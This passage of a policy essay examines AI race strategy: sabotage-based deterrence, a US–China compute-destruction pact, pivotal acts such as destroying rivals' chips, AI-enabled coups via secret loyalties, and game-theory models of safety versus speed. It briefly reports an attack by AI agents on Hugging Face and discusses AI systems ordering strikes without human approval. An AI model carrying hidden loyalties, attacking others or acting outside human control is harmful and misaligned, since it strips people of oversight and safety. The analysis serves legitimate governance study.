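Nuclear deterrence discourages states from using weapons they already have, while MAIM discourages them from developing the technology at all. A nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it, and an attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike a rival that had not attacked anyone, based on a judgment about what the rival's research would lead to.

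Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM also depends on AI projects staying exposed to sabotage. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side's weapons can survive a first strike, which is why countries put missiles in submarines and hardened silos.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, and argue that critics judge it by the wrong standard. The prospect of losing an AI project is supposed to be enough to deter a state, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation or even on the victim knowing who was responsible. They see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack, while China and the United States both do. Hendrycks and Khoja call such action pre-emption, but force used when no attack is imminent usually counts as preventive, which is harder to justify.

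Delaney roughly estimates how likely the theory is to hold, with China as the country that is behind. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of the situation that *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as the default. The figures are personal guesses, and they are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

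### Threats that back an agreement

States could also threaten sabotage to enforce limits they have already accepted. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would refuse a halt unless they had a way to detect and stop cheating. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, made such a threat central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July.

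Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centers where each side could inspect the other's work. By the plan's estimate, the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a country would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage from the rest.

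A country that cheated would face what the plan calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending coded permission to continue. Unlike MAIM, which relies on spies and a vague line, this arrangement has inspectors and a written rule.

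Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but worries about what would happen if it failed. The plan pauses progress in software while the world keeps building chips, and each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year with the computing power of 2030 would speed up as follows:

| Year the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
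|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

By 2040, inspectors would have only hours to detect cheating, and the other side would have to destroy the cheating side's data centers almost at once, which it might not want to do. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centers and join the race. Under the plan, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only about a tenth as much if both sides lost their data centers and fell back on stored chips. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of both economies.

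Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the last person who could recognize a false alarm. Forethought also proposes to stop building chips and let software improve slowly, which would make any intelligence explosion slower. But new software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

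*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more basic objection that Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power but barely covers how the two would make decisions together. They would have to agree repeatedly on how capable AI may become, and threatening to bomb data centers is a poor way to settle ordinary disagreements.

A threat milder than sabotage might be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep each other slow because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race too. This works only if both would rather go slowly together than race together. As an alternative to threats of preventive war, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China combine mutual restraint with assurances to each other and greater resilience. Neither approach would stop a government that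 thought it could win the race safely, which is the case where supporters of MAIM think sabotage is most necessary.

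## The case for using a lead to stop every other project

Deterrence and joint slowdowns have to restrain everyone for as long as anyone can build dangerous AI. Some people doubt that any arrangement between rivals could last that long. They want the first project that builds very advanced AI safely to use it to stop all the others, before one of them builds an AI that nobody can control.

### One careless successor

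Part of the idea comes from Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), written before there was much of a race to build advanced AI. Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It might only enforce a few basic conditions, such as security, and hardly affect daily life. Any singleton could solve problems that independent states fail to solve, including arms races.

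A project with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton by preventing anyone else from catching up. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that it might be worth developing AI in a way that gives somebody this advantage, so that they could use it to "stabilize the world" if necessary. The holder could take control of dangerous technology, or watch closely enough to intercept anyone about to use it destructively. They also recommend improving ordinary international cooperation.

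Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is the "pivotal act". The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment, first defined the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using it for an event that secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but an increase from 50% to 51%, though welcome, would not.

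Some pivotal acts would not require attacking anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that in five weeks they could do about 1,000 years of work on controlling AI. But the usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the world's advanced AI chips. Yudkowsky, who did not recommend doing this, chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a project would need, and because it showed how frightening any real plan would be.

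The argument for a pivotal act runs as follows:

1. One project's success in building safe AI does not make anyone else's AI safe.
2. Chips are widespread and methods leak, so more and more groups will be able to build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky guessed that five others would be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader.
3. A single failure could kill everyone, which leaves no chance to learn from it.
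4. A weak AI that is easy to control can't prevent this. If it could, people could probably do the job already without it.
5. The leader must therefore use a powerful AI to stop the others while it is still ahead.

Suppose that the leader and each of five followers independently have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 47%. If the leader goes first and, having succeeded, stops the other five, the total chance is only 10%. This comparison assumes that a safe AI could not protect the world from a dangerous one that came later, for example by finding vaccines quickly or repairing insecure software. If it could, the leader would have much less reason to attack anyone.

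### Why persuasion might come too late

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that even a few major governments could not stop someone else from building AGI three months or two years later, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He thought a pause by the leading projects would only postpone the danger, because better hardware and algorithms would keep bringing AGI within reach of smaller groups.

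He was hardly more hopeful about a pivotal act. His main worry was technical, because an AI able to destroy every advanced chip could also kill everyone, and nobody knew how to make such an AI safe. By 2025 he and Nate Soares were arguing for a halt by all states, though he had earlier thought governments would never manage one.

In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued against relying on governments. He pointed out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite alarming demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. A ban should have been easier than restraining AI, because people know what a plague looks like and there is much less money in engineering one. About a year later he conceded some ground, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more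 capable AI.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if projects continue unchecked, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. He objects to having the first safe project shut down the rest by force. He thinks that intending to do this causes harm years before anyone could act on it.

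A lab that plans to attack its competitors needs employees who will go along with it. Critch expects such people to distrust outsiders and, as the lab grows, each other. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, perhaps without being sure it was safe. Staff who left would take news of the plan with them. People at other labs would then fear for their property and even their lives, and take more risks to get ahead.

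They might also attack first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a country that learns its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year, and must either surrender or gamble on destroying the enemy's program. A developer that expected a rival to burn its chips would be in a similar position. It would have reason to hide its computers, and a government backing it would have another motive for sabotage.

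Critch wants AI companies to show their alarming capabilities to influential outsiders well before they reach AGI, so that those outsiders help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should be able to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, perhaps with electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that wreck electronics), but he doesn't think AI labs should build the means to do it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many states and companies each build a part of such a system. This "pivotal process" could reach the same result as a pivotal act without any one party imposing it on the world. Critch says it would be safer and more practical to attempt than a pivotal act, though he doesn't promise that it would succeed.

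Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentle because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. These are fair questions, and a process with many participants could end in as much coercion as a single act. But the questions don't show that a private company should do the coercing.

Wentworth thought Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral plan without comparing it to the alternative. He thought one project was so much more likely to succeed than all the major governments together that the better odds outweighed the fear it would cause. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that had to come before it. Another commenter doubted that those intentions mattered much, because labs already had so many reasons to race. The intentions may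 not make labs race much faster, but ordinary commercial rivalry doesn't give a company reason to fear that a competitor will destroy its data centers.

Another reply was that every extra participant in a pivotal process could slow the most careful project just as reckless ones were catching up. A defender of pivotal acts compared this to American regulators restricting COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The restrictions prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm.

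As a compromise, someone else proposed that nobody should found a lab to commit a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team should commit one if it finds itself able to. This would avoid some of the trouble with recruiting. But rivals could not easily tell a team that would act if it became able to from one that had been planning to all along.

Events in 2026 gave Critch's approach some support. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the kind of demonstration he expected to change minds, although nobody staged it for that purpose. Within two months, the heads of the leading American companies were calling for slower development, but the government was harder to persuade.

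The case for a pivotal act depends heavily on how much governments can achieve. If regulation cut each follower's risk in the earlier example from 10% to 2%, the overall chance of disaster without a pivotal act would be 19% instead of 47%. Even an act certain to work would then be worthwhile only if the leader's own risk stayed below 19%. A plan that frightened everyone into hurrying could push that risk above 19%.

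### How much force it would take

One of Wentworth's critics pointed out that destroying the chips would not be enough, because governments would treat the team responsible as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The team would need to be able to defeat every army, and then perhaps to govern. Wentworth agreed that something would also have to stop new chips from being made. He mentioned, as illustrations rather than serious plans, AI-written propaganda and tiny machines that seek out chips and are nearly impossible to eradicate.

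A leader could also use much milder pressure:

| What the leader does | How it works | What rivals can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds technology | Keeps its best models and methods secret, and blocks distillation | Make their own discoveries, more slowly |
| Buys rivals out | Offers money, shares or access to its AI if they stop | Refuse, or leave and start a new project |
| Applies economic pressure | Cuts off chips, customers or finance | Find other suppliers or make their own chips |
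| Sabotages computers | Corrupts training runs or deletes models | Restore copies kept offline |
| Uses armed force | Destroys data centers and chip factories | Hide, rebuild or retaliate |

A company can do the first two by itself, though competition authorities might block a buyout of a major rival. Serious economic pressure usually requires a government, as with the American restrictions on chips. Critch counts an action as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Sabotage would count, as would flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get competitors closed down by law. A threat would count even if the leader never carried it out, but keeping a discovery secret would not.

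The milder measures can delay other projects, but they won't stop all of them permanently. Buyouts could even attract new competitors, because people might start AI projects in the hope that the leader would pay them to stop. Sabotage would have to reach every project in the world, including backups that aren't connected to any network. To be sure of stopping everyone, a leader would therefore need enormous power for as long as others could start again.

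### The power to rule everyone else

A project with that much power could do more than prevent dangerous AI. Bostrom warned in a 2005 paper that a bad singleton could ruin a whole civilization. When one state becomes oppressive or adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, and other states can overtake it, intervene, or give reformers a better example to follow. Under a singleton, none of this would be possible because there would be no other states.

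*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could fill the army or government with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. A few officials or executives could have exclusive access to superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

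Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a chief executive could use this access to hide loyalties so well that nobody else could detect them. The group would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. The danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, as a pivotal act requires. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over 30 years, though there are no past cases to base this figure on.

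Bostrom has described how the fear of being excluded later restrains conspirators. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25, and so on. Each conspirator therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. AI could weaken this restraint, because a leader whose AI does the work of the other conspirators has less to fear from them.

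Davidson and his colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to supervise the leading projects more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would be hard to combine with a pivotal act, which depends on one project having abilities that nobody else can match. In the "nice case" described on Arbital, the AI prevents hostile superintelligences only temporarily and with acceptable damage, but even then nobody could make the project give up its power afterwards.

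Some developers have written rules against taking power in this way. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power." Anthropic went further in the January 2026 version of its constitution, the document it uses to shape the character of its Claude models. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude must also refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It should see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a takeover has always needed, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's fear that robots would never disobey a dictator.

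Under Anthropic's constitution, legitimacy depends on whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. A company that secretly destroyed its competitors' chips would fail all three tests, so a model that followed the constitution should refuse to help with this standard example of a pivotal act. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic can revise it. Executives who wanted to seize power could train a separate model without that restriction, and the company's inspectors or the government would have to discover it in time to stop them.

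## Does competition lower safety? What the formal models show

Most people who want restraint believe that rivals push each other into taking risks that none of them would take alone. Supporters of winning the race have to believe that this effect is small. Economists and philosophers have studied it with formal models, in which they specify what each developer wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium. These models can show what would have to be true for competition to make developers careless, and which remedies would then work, but they can't show that real companies behave this way.

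### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never switch their AIs on.

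A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth just under *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower behind, which is *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

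With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20% chance of a payoff of 1. If it stays behind, it has a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, staying behind would be worth 0.25 to the follower, but overtaking with a safety level just under 0.3 would be worth nearly 0.3. The follower would therefore overtake, and the leader's extra caution would raise the chance of disaster to just over 70%.

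The chance of disaster for other leads and enmities is:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

These results give some support to the view that a careful country or company should build a large lead, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take precautions and still win. But when two teams are level, neither takes any precautions. The fear of losing also makes the race more dangerous. A team that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe has an enmity of 1, and needs twice the lead of a team with an enmity of 0.5 to take the same precautions. Proposals to share the winnings, such as the windfall clause, would lower enmity if the losers got some of the money.

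The follower in the model is always willing to take more risk than the leader. People in a laboratory race also tended to take more risk when they fell behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

### Why more information can hurt

Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens on average when chance decides how capable each team is. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability. The table applies their formulas to a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, where the maximum is twice what a team can gain by abandoning safety.

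| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and so does adding teams. The average gap between first and second place falls from a third of the range of capability with two teams to a sixth with five, so the winner among five usually has a rival close behind.

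Information increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting its precautions would change the result, but it knows that they will matter if it wins. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones see that they can win only by taking risks. When everybody's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows that it must cut its own precautions. A leader with a distant rival can keep its precautions, but in this example that benefit is smaller than the added danger from close races.

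In some cases, more information or more competitors lower the risk instead of raising it. If capability ranges only from 0 to 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. More competitors can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

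In this model the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when luck matters little. In one of their examples, this happens once a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a team about a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more, public information is safer. They also found that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests could cause a disaster too, because each side's own caution then protects it less.

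Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have calmed the race. But when the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Americans learned that their rival was slightly ahead, and they sped up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and other historical races might not fit it.

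The finding matters for the outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside each lab. If they told every company how capable its rivals' unreleased models were, they might reassure some and alarm others. Reporting whether a company was keeping its safety promises would probably be less risky.

### Three labs, one prize and a shared danger

Labs in a newer model choose how fast to go, whereas Armstrong's teams choose how careful to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever it chooses.

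Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before the models become very dangerous, but it also means living with each dangerous model for longer, so delay isn't automatically safer. With three labs racing, a catastrophe at any one wipes out all of them. If they survive, they divide half of the industry's value equally, and one lab wins the other half. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins that half 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

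Gan's main result is the condition that tells us where racing labs stop speeding up:

*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

Here *V* is how much the total hazard would fall if every lab took a month longer. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, given that it hasn't yet, and Gan adds it up over the whole takeoff. *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less money is worth if it comes a month later), *k* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's value.

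The condition comes from one lab's decision about whether to wait another month. If it waits alone, the hazard falls by only a third of *V*, because the other two labs carry on. But the lab bears the full loss from waiting, which in Gan's scenario is 0.25% for getting its money later and 2.5% for its worse odds of winning the prize. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a third of *V* is more than 2.75%, or *V* is above about 8.3%. A rule that delayed every lab by a month would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so it would be worthwhile whenever *V* was above 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the added safety a racing lab would need.

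| | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize goes by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The unlimited common rule would be best for the labs themselves, and by Gan's formulas it would make them worth more than three times as much as racing does. But the labs would not keep a voluntary promise to follow it, since each would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even though they fear the catastrophe.

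A lab that spent only 0.06% of its computing on capability would nearly halt its capability work. It finishes in 69 months only because its computing power grows so much that 0.06% of it at the end is more than the lab's whole supply at the start. If governments also restricted chips, the expected delay would be even longer.

The race has two causes. Labs compete for the prize, and each lab ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. Changing either one would help a great deal, because the two causes multiply each other. In the table, giving the prize away by lottery removes 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule, but this doesn't mean the prize is nearly the whole cause. If labs still competed for it but took full account of the danger to their rivals, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%.

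### What would slow Gan's labs down

One lab's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of the drop when the same limit binds all three. The result lends support to Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would accomplish little, though the drop is still substantial.

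In its ideal form, open publication works as well as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would advance together and nobody could get ahead. A lab that worked faster would bring everyone, including itself, closer to the danger. Armstrong's result seems to point the other way, but it concerns labs learning how close their rivals are, which can make them hurry. Learning everything a rival knows removes the lead they were competing for. Gan points out that real publication comes late, leaves out some private research and reaches foreign competitors. Releasing the weights of a finished model would be much less effective, because the lab that made it would already be working on the next one.

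The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race, but its audits could still make development safer. If the audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

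### A scenario, and what happens when it changes

The 18 months and the 75% are not predictions of the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing on capability. The model's own contribution is the comparison with the common rule, and that comparison also moves with the inputs:

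| Change to the scenario | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Full-speed development is less dangerous | 25% | 4% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 75% | 4% |
| The prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 49% | 6% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |

In the rows for less dangerous development and a longer takeoff, Gan readjusted the strength of the contest so that racing labs would still choose 50%. The common rule is much safer in every row, but the benefit ranges from about 21 percentage points to about 71. The prize also matters less when the danger is lower. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the labs' neglect of each other's safety explains more of the gap, on average, than the prize does. If that chance is below about 12%, labs would spend more than half of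 their computing on capability even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those cover AI's dangers in general, while Gan's figure applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens.

The most important input may be how much extra time reduces the risk. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan took the 40% from an AI Futures Project estimate for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, even a common rule would not slow the labs down, because a longer takeoff would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer. People who think that researchers need more advanced models before they can make progress should therefore expect much less from a slowdown than Gan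 does.

### Fewer competitors, or more

Gan also varied the number of labs. Two racing labs devote 11% of their computing to capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Four labs devote 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. Each additional lab gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. When Gan assumed that each lab added its own danger, extra competitors could make every lab slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rose in every case from one lab to five.

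*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects that achieving AGI would do that firm more harm than good.

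A made-up example shows how that could be rational. Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise brings its developer a profit of 20. Developing it is then worth −10 on average, so no firm should want to. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −25, while a firm that joins and has an even chance of winning can expect −17.5, so it joins. This answers Katja Grace's doubt about whether other people's racing can be a reason to race, but only if joining doesn't add to the danger. If one more competitor raised the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 35%, the firm would do better to stay out.

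Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of competitors through mergers can improve safety. The effect of limiting computing power depends on how many firms are competing. In their model, more resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and caution, but in a crowded industry they make it more dangerous. Cutting the supply of chips without reducing the number of firms could therefore make AGI less safe if there are few firms and safer if there are many.

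The two models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about the research, reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway, a little restraint by one lab can make the others speed up.

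Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes firms that wait to enter a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. These firms sometimes release AI too early and sometimes too late. They are more likely to release it too early when their technologies are similar, as when developers copy one another's methods.

### When rules help and when they only slow progress

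If competition can cause either too much risk or too much caution, a rule against unsafe work won't always help. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to find out when it would. They used evolutionary game theory to model which behavior spreads when developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best strategy.

In each race, two developers try to reach a large prize. A safe developer takes every precaution. An unsafe one takes none and works faster, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and has a 60% chance of disaster. Leaving out small costs and early profits, a developer's expected reward for each month of racing is:

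| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers each get half the prize (0.5). An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.6. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which unsafe work spreads and each developer ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.5.

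The outcome depends on the chance of disaster:

| Chance of disaster | Behavior that spreads | What is best for the developers | Effect of a rule against unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Makes developers better off |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

Between about 67% and 78%, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which both developers would be content to stay safe together. Unsafe work still spreads because a safe developer gets nothing whenever it meets an unsafe one. With more developers in each race, at least one is more likely to be unsafe, so rules are needed over a wider range.

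Using these thresholds to regulate frontier AI could be a terrible mistake. The bottom of the range looks permissive because the unsafe developer bears the loss. Han and colleagues found that sharing the loss among all the competitors didn't change the thresholds for short races, but this still leaves out harm to people outside the race. A 30% chance of disaster might be acceptable if the disaster is a ruined product, but not if it could kill people who had no say in the matter.

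The length of the race also matters. If the prize is very far away, developers care more about what they can earn along the way, and safe behavior usually spreads without help. The outcome then depends on how likely unsafe developers are to get caught. When the danger is small, strict monitoring can discourage risks that would have been worth taking.

Regulators rarely know the chance of disaster in advance, which makes it harder to choose a remedy. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compared punishment with reward. A safe developer could slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slowed the developer that took it. Punishment reduced unsafe work across a wider range of these slowdowns, but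 strong punishment also suppressed useful risk-taking when the danger was low. Rewards avoided that problem, but worked only if they sped up the recipient more than they slowed the giver. The results favor rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when there is good reason to think it is very dangerous.

Developers might race more safely if they could make a voluntary promise with a penalty for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can agree beforehand to work safely. Those who sign and then cheat are penalised, while those who refuse to sign may do as they like. Signatories work safely only against others who have signed, so refusing doesn't bring an easy win. At intermediate levels of risk, these commitments usually reduced unsafe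 work more than punishment alone, and they left low-risk innovation undisturbed.

In the model, some developers signed and cheated if penalties were weak. The White House Accord is also voluntary, but it has no penalties. Rivals also don't become less careful toward a company that stays out, so the Accord lacks the pressure that makes signing worthwhile in the model.

### What the models take for granted

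All these models assume that being careful puts a developer at some disadvantage in the race. Armstrong's model subtracts safety from each team's score, Gan's has labs use the same chips for safety and capability, and Han's assumes that safe developers are slower. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the chance of a safe AGI depend on how long a developer waits before deploying it. None of the models tests whether this disadvantage exists or how large it is, so they can't be evidence that it exists.

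The trade-off between safety and speed is plausible for a long test that delays a release, but less obvious for work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, since customers may pay for that. The law can also change the trade-off. Han and colleagues point out that a company developing a vaccine has to convince the authorities that it is safe before making a profit, while an AI company can usually release its product without doing so. If governments could block dangerous models, as Amodei proposes, competition could reward caution, because a developer that skipped its tests might finish first but be unable to sell its model.

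Most of the models also treat disaster as a single event that ends the game for everyone. In Armstrong's model, it leaves every team with nothing, and in Gan's and Fudenberg and Koh's, it destroys the value of every competing firm. This gives even a selfish developer some reason to be careful, but it leaves out accidents that people survive. A company might lose its customers after a smaller accident, and that prospect would give it a stronger private reason for caution than a danger it shares with its rivals. A smaller accident might also change how dangerous everyone thinks the race is, as the July attack on Hugging Face did for Altman and Amodei. These models can't include such a change because the game ends at the first disaster.

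## Does competition lower safety? What experiments and company conduct show

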